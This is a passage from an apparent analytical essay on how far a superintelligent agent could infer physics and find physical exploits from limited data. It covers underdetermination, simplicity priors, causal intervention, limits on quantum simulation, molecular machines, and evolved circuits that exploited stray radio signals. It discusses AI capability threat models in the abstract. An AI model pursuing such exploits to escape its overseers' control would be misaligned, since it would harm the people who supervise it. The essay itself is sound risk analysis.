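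With the webcam alone, the reasoner faces *underdetermination*, meaning that several theories fit the available data equally well. Perhaps the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or objects simply accelerate downwards unless something stops them. The camera might also be on a spaceship that is speeding up. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner must suppose an unseen body some 10²⁵ times as massive as an apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. It must then guess how the force varies with distance. Over a fall of half a metre, an inverse-square pull strengthens by one part in six million, and an inverse-cube pull by one part in four million.

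Some of titotal's critics answer that a superintelligence would readily imagine a world larger than the picture, and that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly weakens as the area of the sphere it covers grows. Both are good reasons to include Newton's law among the candidate theories. Relativity may belong there too, since one of the facts it explains most neatly is that objects of different masses fall at the same rate. The weak reading therefore holds up fairly well against titotal's objections, but nothing in the frames would justify acting on one of these theories instead of another.

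titotal also played a trick on the reader. The two pictures that illustrate the post, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Someone who confidently deduced either theory from them would have been reasoning badly. Defenders can fairly reply that somebody must have made the pictures, in a universe whose laws allow for people and computers. But those laws need not be the ones that move the apple on the screen.

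### Would light, brevity or more video help?

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim say that titotal should have looked at light and colour, which carry far more information than the apple's fall. Shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple bend it. A superintelligence might work from the behaviour of light to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. Light would help it understand the scene, but a webcam discards most of the information a physicist would want. It records three numbers for each pixel, the brightness through a red, a green and a blue filter, and many different mixtures of wavelengths give the same three numbers. The superintelligence doesn't know how the filters work or that light has wavelengths at all. It also couldn't easily see that light takes time to travel, because light crosses a metre in about 3 nanoseconds and the gap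 between frames is ten million times as long.

A cleverer version of this answer starts from the apple's existence. In a world with only Newton's mechanics and classical electromagnetism, atoms would collapse because their electrons would radiate away their energy. An agent that could work out which simple laws allow apples, grass and people who make cameras would have evidence that doesn't depend on the camera's resolution. But it would be better evidence for quantum mechanics than for general relativity, and the agent would have to derive an apple from each candidate set of laws, an enormous calculation even if it already knew the laws.

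Another answer is that relativity is short. Einstein's central equation fits on one line:

$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. A mind familiar with the geometry of curved spaces might find this as simple as Newton's law, or simpler. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that many makeshift theories could fit the same facts. He imagines physicists who patch Newton's theory repeatedly until somebody unifies the patches, and who then insist that nobody could have found the simple theory sooner. A simplicity prior penalises such patches, but his example is the orbit of Mercury, where Newton's theory fails and needs a correction. Newton's theory doesn't fail for the apple, and the rule "everything here accelerates downwards at the same rate" is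 shorter than either theory of gravity and predicts the frames just as well.

Whether a theory counts as short also depends on the language used to state it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 review, gives the example of an equation that is simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. The review also offers an argument for simplicity that doesn't depend on counting symbols. A flexible theory spreads its probability over many possible results, so it gives less to the one that occurs. If one theory allows ten equally likely positions for the apple and another allows a thousand, and the apple turns up in one of the ten, the result favours the narrower theory by a factor of 100. This argument would favour steady acceleration over a theory that lets the apple move anywhere, but it can't distinguish between theories that predict the same positions.

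Neth also points out that some programming languages make it easier to describe ten zeros followed by ones than endless zeros, so a reasoner who uses one of them will expect a one after ten zeros. The length of a program that translates between two languages limits how much description lengths can differ between them, but if the translator is 1,000 bits long, switching languages could easily reverse a 200-bit difference. With enough data, ideal reasoners come to agree whichever language they started with, but Neth shows that computable approximations don't always do so. Three frames are far too little data in any case. Even *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), which argues for the approach, lists short sequences and the choice of language among its weaknesses. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that a poor enough choice of language can make the bounds on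 error arbitrarily large.

So if the machine did rank Einstein above Newton after three frames of the apple, the ranking would be due almost entirely to its original choice of language. That choice would be a form of prior knowledge, and somebody would have to explain how the machine got a language so well suited to our universe.

Besides the law, a program that prints the frames must specify the camera, the lighting, the apple and its surroundings, which probably take far more bits than the law does. A hypothesis with a more complicated law could therefore be shorter overall if it allowed a shorter description of the scene.

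The most promising approach is to replace the three frames with minutes of varied video, or a view of the sky. Pendulums, collisions and spinning objects would provide much better evidence about motion than one apple, and a superintelligence could plausibly get most of Newton's mechanics from them. In 2009, Schmidt and Lipson at Cornell University reported a program that found conservation laws, which are rules about quantities that stay constant, in measurements of moving objects. The discussion *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* cited this result as evidence for Yudkowsky's claim. A commenter, Silas Barta, objected that people had done most of the work by choosing the relevant variables, picking heavy objects that air resistance barely affects, and telling the program to look for constants. He compared this to supplying 89 bits of a 90-bit answer and being surprised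 when the machine finds the last one. Yudkowsky agreed that the result did not support his claim.

Watching the sky would help more. Planets move through a near vacuum at very different distances from the sun, so years of watching them would give good evidence for an inverse-square law. General relativity would still be difficult to infer. A webcam that spreads 60 degrees over 1,000 pixels has pixels about 216 arcseconds wide, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, which is a fifth of a pixel. The sun bends starlight passing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds, less than a hundredth of a pixel, and glare hides those stars except during an eclipse. For stars 90 degrees from the sun, the bending is only about 0.004 arcseconds. A superintelligence could extract more from these images than people can, but a telescope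 would make the task much easier.

titotal concedes that no real machine would be as starved of data as the one in the thought experiment. The objection that carries over to better-supplied machines is that observations have to suit the question, which often means isolating one influence from the others.

### Watching and intervening

An agent that wants to exploit a physical system needs to know what will happen if it changes something, and even unlimited passive data may not reveal this. Suppose it watches a sealed device in which the current and the temperature of the casing rise and fall together. The current may be heating the casing. But some materials conduct better when they are warm, so the heat may be raising the current. Let I and T be the current and the temperature, each measured from its average in units of its typical variation, and suppose their correlation is 0.8. The two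 explanations are

$$T = 0.8\,I + \text{noise} \qquad\text{or}\qquad I = 0.8\,T + \text{noise}$$

If I and T follow bell curves and the noise has a variance of 0.36 in each case, both equations produce exactly the same pattern of data. More observation won't separate them, and neither will a simplicity prior, because they are equally long. The agent could tell them apart in a few trials by warming the casing by two units with a flame. The current would stay at its average if the first explanation is right, and rise by 1.6 units on average if the second is.

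*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge. Observational knowledge covers what tends to occur together, interventional knowledge covers what would happen if someone changed something, and counterfactual knowledge covers what would have happened if things had gone differently. Anyone who knows a higher level can work out the lower ones, but usually can't work out a higher level from a lower one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports that Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions.

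Pickard's accident with the crystal detector was an intervention of this kind. He could have listened for years with the battery connected and never learned that the set worked without it.

Passive data can sometimes identify causes. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (2012) notes that if the relationships are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, observation alone can separate causal structures that would otherwise look alike. Knowing the order of events or the laws involved can also help. Astronomers can't move planets, but they have learned a great deal from watching them because the planets are already largely isolated from other influences. Observers seldom have this advantage inside a machine or a living cell, where many influences change together.

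Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments an agent needs. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) calculated how many experiments it takes to find every causal relation among N variables, assuming no hidden causes, no feedback and no sampling bias. Randomising one variable at a time can take N − 1 experiments, but randomising well-chosen combinations of variables takes at most log₂(N) + 1. For 1,024 variables, that reduces the number from 1,023 to 11, though in the worst case the experimenter needs all 11.

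## If the basic laws are known, why can't every useful effect be calculated?

An agent that has read all published physics can look up the theory of gravity and the equations for electrons, atoms and light. If these laws cover everything that happens in an ordinary room, any undiscovered physical exploit there must depend on a consequence that nobody has worked out or a measurement that nobody has made, not on an unknown law. The agent might hope to calculate such consequences.

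### Are the laws of everyday matter complete?

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that the basic laws behind everyday phenomena are known. He calls on the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It is an effective field theory, which describes events up to some energy Λ and accounts for the effects of higher-energy physics through a few constants and a series of small corrections. The corrections shrink as powers of E/Λ, where E is the energy of the event. Accelerators have explored individual particle collisions up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while the bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts. If Λ is 10¹¹ electronvolts, a correction proportional to (E/Λ)² would change chemistry by about one part in 10²¹.

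Carroll also considers undiscovered particles. Any particle that could push on electrons should also appear when electrons collide with their antiparticles. Such collisions have revealed no new particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts that interacts with matter even as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one interacts with an atom. Experiments also show that any unknown force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity.

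*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a blog about computational complexity, objects that leading thinkers in many eras, including the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton, would have made the same claim. Carroll answers that nobody could tell from Newton's law of gravity where it would fail, whether at high speeds, in strong gravity or in very weak gravity, but an effective field theory includes the range of energies where it should hold. This answer assumes that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality (roughly, that widely separated events don't affect each other) hold throughout that range. Carroll considers these assumptions well tested but does not claim to have proved them.

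He adds that the last discovery in fundamental physics to be put to practical use was arguably the pion, a particle found in 1947. Since then, engineers have found better ways to manipulate particles they already knew about. A future counterpart of the air conditioner is therefore unlikely to use an unknown law of physics, but it could easily use an unknown arrangement of atoms.

In 1929, Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. He called for practical approximations, and people have been looking for better ones ever since.

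### Three hundred particles

Some particles have two possible states, such as an electron whose spin points up or down. Two of them have four joint arrangements, and quantum mechanics gives each arrangement its own number, called an amplitude. The state of n such particles is

$$|\psi\rangle = \sum_{s} c_s\,|s\rangle$$

where s runs over all 2ⁿ arrangements and c_s is the amplitude of each. For 300 particles there are 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Bigger computers barely help, because a memory a million times as large has room for only 20 more particles.

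Laughlin and Pines, in *The Theory of Everything* (2000), write that nobody can solve the Schrödinger equation accurately for more than about ten particles, and that no computer ever will. In his lecture for the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Walter Kohn suggested that the full quantum state of more than about 1,000 electrons is not a legitimate scientific concept. *Density Functionals of Chemical Bonding* explains that this is because nobody could represent such a state accurately or measure it.

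But nobody needs 2³⁰⁰ separate numbers if most of them follow from the others. If the particles were independent, two numbers for each would be enough, or 600 in all. Real electrons do affect one another, but mostly when they are close together. The quantum chemist Garnet Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, points out that chemists can reason about one part of a molecule because distant parts hardly change it. Several methods take advantage of this. One of them, the matrix product state, stores two tables of D × D numbers for each two-level particle, where a larger D allows stronger quantum links between the two halves of the system. With D = 1,000 and 300 particles, the total is

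$$300 \times 2 \times 1{,}000^2 = 6\times10^8$$

numbers, which fit on a laptop. The method is most efficient for particles in a chain, and D has to grow when many distant particles are linked.

*Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) examined a range of molecules and materials and found that such shortcuts could reach high accuracy without the amount of computation growing exponentially. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (January 2026) reported success on a cluster of iron, sulfur and molybdenum atoms that bacteria use to split nitrogen molecules, a problem many people had expected to need a quantum computer. The limit of ten particles therefore applies to brute force, and good approximations can handle many more particles.

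### How hard can the problem get?

No shortcut is likely to work for every system. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, studied electrons on a grid with a separate magnetic field at each site. By choosing the fields, they could encode any problem in a class called QMA, so a fast way to calculate the lowest energy of any such grid would also solve every QMA problem quickly. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a QMA problem, but computer scientists believe it can't always find one quickly. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) proved a similar result without the magnetic fields. So even a superintelligence with a quantum computer probably couldn't quickly find the lowest energy of every arrangement of electrons.

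These results concern worst cases. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) warns that they mark a boundary without giving "any indication of the distance from the wall". Schuch and Verstraete themselves note that much lower accuracy is usually enough.

The worst cases may also matter less for physics than for computer science. In disordered magnets called spin glasses, the lowest-energy state can be extremely hard to compute. But a real spin glass gets stuck in some other state as it cools, so an agent can predict what the magnet will do without computing the lowest-energy state. It needs to simulate the magnet's behaviour over time, which a large enough quantum computer could do efficiently, since it can hold the state of 300 two-level particles in 300 quantum bits.

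### Calculating a band gap

In practice, people struggle with much more ordinary problems, such as calculating a material's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, so anyone looking for new electronic effects would want to know it.

Physicists usually start with density functional theory (DFT). Kohn showed that they don't have to follow individual electrons, because, as *From digital hype to analogue reality* explains, it is enough to know the average number at each point in space. On a grid with ten points in each direction, the full state of ten electrons takes 10³⁰ numbers, while the density takes only 1,000. The lowest energy is

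$$E_0 = \min_{\rho}\left\{\int V(\mathbf r)\,\rho(\mathbf r)\,d\mathbf r + F[\rho]\right\}$$

where ρ is the density, V describes the pull of the atomic nuclei, and F covers the electrons' motion and their repulsion of one another. F is the same for every material, so a single formula for it would serve all of chemistry. Unfortunately, nobody has an exact formula that a computer can use, and what Schuch and Verstraete proved makes an efficient one very unlikely.

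Physicists therefore approximate F. The simplest common approximation, the local density approximation, treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. It often gives a band gap of half the true value or less. A method called GW takes more computation but accounts better for how electrons affect one another. In 2006, Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested an elaborate version of GW. Its band gaps were much closer to the true values, but still off by about 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

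The computing time for the local approximation grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and for GW as the fourth power. If each takes an hour for 100 electrons, then for 1,000 electrons the local approximation would take six weeks and GW 14 months. For 10,000 electrons, the local approximation would take 114 years and GW about 11,400 years. Both methods soon become impractical, even though neither computing time grows exponentially.

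Physicists also need experiments to decide which approximation to trust. They usually test several on similar materials with known properties and keep the ones that match the measurements. In studies of the bacterial enzyme that contains the iron cluster, Chan says, researchers look for results on which different versions of DFT agree and then check them against experimental data. Laughlin and Pines call such schemes "art keyed to experiment". They warn that these methods are least reliable when data are scarce and the behaviour has no precedent, as when an agent is looking for an effect nobody has seen.

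An agent could reduce this dependence on experiments. Some methods approach the exact answer with more computation, so it could use them on small systems to test faster approximations. But sometimes the number of calculations is a bigger problem than their accuracy. According to Chan, DFT is usually accurate enough to give the energy of a drug molecule attached to a protein, but predicting how strongly the drug binds requires averaging over the motion of all the atoms. This takes about 100 million energy calculations even under optimistic assumptions, so each must take under a millisecond to finish in a day. The binding strength is also a small difference between two large quantities, so small errors matter more.

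### Chaos and impurities

No amount of computing can make up for poor starting data when small errors grow quickly. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, illustrates this with pool balls in his book *Radical Abundance*. A participant in the discussion under *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, an online essay, quotes him at length. If a ball hits another slightly off-centre, the second ball leaves at a slightly wrong angle, and the error grows as it travels. For balls of diameter b that travel a distance d between impacts, an initial error δ₀ becomes roughly

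$$\delta_n \approx \delta_0\left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^n$$

after n impacts. With balls 5.7 cm across and half a metre between impacts, the error grows almost ninefold each time. An error the width of an atom exceeds the width of a ball after ten impacts. Drexler gives about the same number, and says that heat alone would disturb even perfect balls this much.

He adds that engineers can often design around chaos. Nobody can predict the swirls in a pipe of turbulent water, but the tap at the end still works reliably. This helps someone who can choose the design, but an agent that wants to exploit a machine somebody else built must deal with whatever chaos is already in it.

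An agent must also deal with a machine's particular defects. Adding one phosphorus atom for every million silicon atoms gives a silicon crystal about five million times as many mobile electrons at room temperature. An agent that could solve every equation exactly would still have to learn how much phosphorus was in the crystal. Drexler similarly notes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel from quantum mechanics, because engineers can look it up in a table or pull a sample until it breaks.

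### More is different

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that understanding is a difficulty separate from limits on computing power and data. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but denied that people could reconstruct the world from those laws.

One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A state that doesn't change over time must be an equal mixture of both orientations, so it has no top or bottom. Sugar molecules are too large to flip this way, so one from a living thing keeps its left- or right-handed form. Anderson challenged his readers to derive ammonia's behaviour from the basic laws without first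 picturing a pyramid. Knowing what to picture is even harder in larger systems. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, about 30 years before they explained it.

Laughlin and Pines go further, arguing that someone with only the basic equation could not work out the rules of such collective states without experiments. They point out that some measurements on superconductors give exact combinations of natural constants, and that approximate calculations can't produce exact results. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) replies that more is different only because our computers will never be big enough.

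Superconductivity gives some support to each side. Physicists eventually derived it from laws they already had, so it was a missing consequence. But they had known since 1911 what they were trying to explain, because Heike Kamerlingh Onnes had observed it in a laboratory. An agent looking for unknown effects would have no such target. Laughlin and Pines's argument about exact results is less convincing, because a theorist can sometimes get an exact result from symmetry or topology without solving the full equation. Physicists have even predicted new states of matter this way.

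### When the calculation came first

Topological insulators are the best example. These materials conduct electricity along their edges or surfaces but not in their interior, and ordinary defects do not easily block the current. Charles Kane and Eugene Mele predicted such a state in graphene in 2005, but the effect was too weak to see. In 2006, Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shoucheng Zhang calculated that a layer of mercury telluride more than about 6.3 nanometres thick would show it. A group in Würzburg confirmed this within about a year. The theorists relied on decades of measurements of mercury telluride and on ideas that other physicists had developed to explain the quantum Hall effect, a related phenomenon that Klaus von Klitzing discovered by experiment in 1980.

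Hydride superconductors, which are rich in hydrogen, took about as long to confirm. In 2014, a Chinese group calculated that hydrogen sulfide would superconduct at up to about 80 kelvin under extreme pressure. Another group predicted that a related compound with more hydrogen would superconduct at 191 to 204 kelvin. Experimenters in Mainz tested hydrogen sulfide and by 2015 had found superconductivity at 203 kelvin, or −70 °C, at about 1.5 million atmospheres. Some of the sample had apparently turned into the second compound. The calculations used DFT and a theory of superconductivity that physicists had tested for half a century. They also included a number for the repulsion between electrons, which theorists usually choose from experience with other superconductors.

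The same methods have done much worse with the cuprates, copper compounds that researchers found by experiment in 1986, because the electrons in cuprates affect one another too strongly for the usual approximations. Chan says that researchers now understand cuprates substantially, though only in part, and that many mysteries remain after almost four decades. Success with hydrides is therefore weak evidence that an agent could predict every kind of superconductor.

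Tsiolkovsky's case for space rockets required much less detail about matter, mainly the heat released by burning fuels, which chemists had already measured. Reaching low orbit takes about 8 km/s, ignoring air resistance. With hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 km/s, a rocket must weigh about six times as much fuelled as empty. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, a high estimate for gunpowder, it must weigh 55 times as much. The first rocket to reach space, in 1944, burned alcohol, and nobody successfully flew a hydrogen-fuelled rocket until 1963, 60 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation.

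Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal for communications satellites used mechanics that was even older. A satellite stays above one point on the equator if it circles the Earth once a day, which fixes its distance from the Earth's centre:

$$r = \left(\frac{GMT^2}{4\pi^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 42{,}200\ \text{km}$$

Here M is the Earth's mass and T is the length of a day. Clarke also needed radio waves to pass through the upper atmosphere. He admitted that he had no direct evidence that they would, only that short waves did not bounce back, and suggested using captured V-2 rockets to check. He was right about the orbit but expected the stations to have crews. The first satellite to hold such a fixed position was launched in 1964.

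All these predictions started from measurements that other people had already made. The theorists needed few or no new measurements because they asked questions for which their approximations worked. An agent that has read all of physics would have far more measurements to start from, so there may be many more predictions of this kind to make, though nobody knows how many.

### Exploratory engineering

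Tsiolkovsky and Clarke did what is now called exploratory engineering. They used established physics to work out in some detail how a future technology could function, though they couldn't build it. Drexler explains that this can succeed even when science is incomplete because engineers try to avoid the unknown, whereas scientists look for it. When engineers can't avoid it, they add a margin of safety. For example, nobody can predict exactly how every crack in an aircraft wing's aluminium will grow, but wings rarely break because engineers make them stronger than they expect to be necessary.

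The estimates Epoch AI has called for would be exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. For example, an analyst might assume that each AI worker needs one advanced chip to run and can replace a human who works remotely, then see how the estimate changes if the AI workers think a hundred times faster. Binder's analysis of solar power found that a robot workforce could double a minimal system in weeks.

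Epoch AI argues that we don't need to predict the work of a superintelligence to judge whether it could develop a technology. If a billion AIs as capable as the best human experts could develop it within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. This reasoning gives a minimum for what smarter AIs can do, but failing to find a path for expert-level AIs wouldn't show that smarter ones had none. Analysts also can't examine a technology that nobody has thought of, and some physical exploits would presumably be like that.

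### Would a molecular machine work at the first attempt?

Yudkowsky has long held that a superintelligence could design molecular machines, including self-replicating ones, without the years of laboratory work that people would need. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* disagrees. It accepts that an experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time, but attributes this to parts that manufacturers have already tested thoroughly. No comparable set of parts exists for new kinds of molecular machine. The laws may describe such a machine perfectly, but nobody can simulate a large one directly from the Standard Model, so its designer would have to make and test the parts.

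Yudkowsky replied in the comments that people had made the same kind of argument about proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and in 2008 people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict that shape. He had claimed only that it could do so for proteins it had chosen because they were easy to predict. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system far short of superintelligence, predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general. His example is a good reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, but it doesn't show that molecular machines are equally predictable. Other commenters pointed out that AlphaFold 2 still made errors and that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to predict everything it will do.

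Yudkowsky's defenders add that the designer can limit itself to molecules it can predict well, with wide safety margins and several alternatives for each part. Once it understands its basic parts, it can treat them as simple units, as circuit designers do with transistors. The essay argues in response that finding reliable parts takes experiments, as it did for the transistor, and that even 10,000 parallel attempts wouldn't work because the necessary data don't exist yet.

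A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a machine has 50 essential parts, and the designer has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each. The chance that they all work is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

If the designer includes two independent versions of every part, and either version is enough, the chance rises to

$$(1-0.05^2)^{50} \approx 0.88$$

Redundancy therefore helps a lot if the errors are independent. If both versions fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in the approximation used to design them, the second adds nothing. The same is true of 10,000 parallel attempts. A designer can reduce this risk by using different approximations for different versions, but it can't be sure how much their errors overlap until it compares them with measurements. The existing literature may contain enough measurements for some parts, but it's an open question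 whether it contains enough for a whole machine. One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion was unwilling to bet either way at even odds, but leaned towards success if forced to choose.

### What learned approximations add

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from an archive of shapes that laboratories had measured over about half a century. It did not solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for each protein. It could make predictions without new experiments only because people had already done a huge number of them. Such a model can be extremely useful for new molecules that resemble those in its training data, but an unforeseen effect may depend on molecules that don't.

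Chan describes other models that learn from quantum calculations and then estimate the forces between atoms far more quickly, which makes problems such as drug binding more manageable. A model trained on DFT calculations reproduces DFT's errors. Researchers can train it on more accurate methods instead, but these need so much computation that the examples have to be small systems, and the model must then generalise to larger ones.

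It is also possible to train a neural network without any examples. The network represents a guess Ψ at the quantum state, and a computer adjusts it to lower the energy

$$E[\Psi] = \frac{\langle\Psi|H|\Psi\rangle}{\langle\Psi|\Psi\rangle} \geq E_0$$

where H is the energy operator from the Schrödinger equation and E₀ is the true lowest energy. No guess can have an energy below E₀, so if the computer evaluates the energies accurately, it can tell which of two guesses is closer to E₀ without consulting an experiment. A superintelligence might improve such methods a great deal. The cost still rises with the number of electrons, however, and the agent has to specify which atoms are present before it can write down H. For a particular piece of silicon, somebody has to measure the phosphorus.

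## How far can trial and error go without theory?

Someone who can build and test a circuit doesn't have to calculate what it will do, because they can measure it with a voltmeter. The measurement includes the effects of the circuit's physical details, even stray phosphorus atoms in the silicon. A machine can repeat such tests many thousands of times without being programmed with any physics, so these searches give an idea of how far trial and error can go by itself.

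The usual method is an evolutionary algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes its ingredients as copying, random variation and selection. The program starts with a population of designs, often random ones, and stores each as a string of bits. It scores every design with a fitness function, a measure of success the experimenter chooses. It then copies the high scorers more often than the low scorers, makes small random changes to the copies, and scores the new generation. The procedure doesn't depend on why a design works.

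### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, was the first person to evolve a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), he used a corner of the chip with 100 cells, each of which normally performs a simple logical operation. The settings took up 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible configurations.

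The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves they had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

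To score a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone. An instrument added up the output voltage over each burst t to give a reading iₜ. The score was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{1\text{ kHz}} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{10\text{ kHz}} i_t\right|$$

where k₁ and k₂ are two almost equal constants, which Thompson chose so that a circuit that merely passed its input to its output would score zero. Each generation had 50 circuits. The program kept the best one unchanged and made the other 49 by splicing and copying the strings of successful parents, flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

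None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

The search succeeded because a slightly better circuit got a slightly higher score. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1. A rough calculation shows why gradual improvement matters. With 2.7 flips per 1,800 bits, any particular bit flips in about one copy in 670. An improvement that needs one particular flip should turn up about every 14 generations, or once an hour. If it needs two particular flips in the same copy, the wait is about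 9,000 generations, or 26 days, and for three it is about 48 years. Splicing can shorten these waits, and so can a harmless flip that survives until the other necessary flip occurs, but the search would still fail if it needed a long series of changes that help only in combination. Building a crystal radio poses this problem because one bad part is enough to keep the set silent, so fixing one of several bad parts produces no detectable improvement.

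Thompson then held cells in the finished circuit at constant values to find out which ones it needed. It needed only 32 of the 100. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet holding that cell constant badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

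He and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later explained part of this. The apparently unconnected cells all lay on or beside the path of signals whose exact delays were critical, so interfering with the cells changed the timing. But they never worked out how the circuit measured the length of a wave. While the input was high, every part they could monitor was inactive, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the circuit responded correctly to how long it had been high. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. Their best guess was that charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere on the chip.

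Thompson reported that the circuit performed worse outside the conditions in which it evolved, although accounts of the experiment often say it stopped working anywhere else. The chip's case had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C during the search. When he heated it to 43 °C and when he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the tones flickered slightly. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model.

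A more recent experiment produced worse failures. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit that emitted pulses at a chosen rate, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, though it recovered once the chip cooled. Some of this variation comes from the chips themselves. A simple oscillator that Whitley and colleagues designed by hand ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz on four supposedly identical chips. Thompson evolved his tone circuit on a chip that has since been discontinued, but *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a successful repeat of the experiment on a modern one.

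### A search for an oscillator finds a radio

Layzell also built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in almost any arrangement through electronic switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how he used it to try to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave by itself, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, and early runs that rewarded only oscillation failed. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise, to give the search a starting point.

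Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, because they were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals stayed steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to pass for oscillation. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very weak signal could produce a voltage. When someone put a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

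The search had found other accidental resources. Some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because the instrument gave them a path to earth. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and restarted only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

These are fully physical exploits, although the physics was ordinary. Any radio engineer could have explained how the board picked up a signal, but nobody had thought to ask whether it would. An agent reasoning from first principles could have predicted the effect only if somebody had told it about the computers in the room. The search did not need to know about them because their signals were already reaching the board.

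Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that acquired a new sense in this way. In 1958, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of iron sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. Pask increased the current whenever the dish responded as he wanted, which allowed more threads to grow. In about half a day, he trained it to tell a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one. He trained others to respond to magnetism and to acidity.

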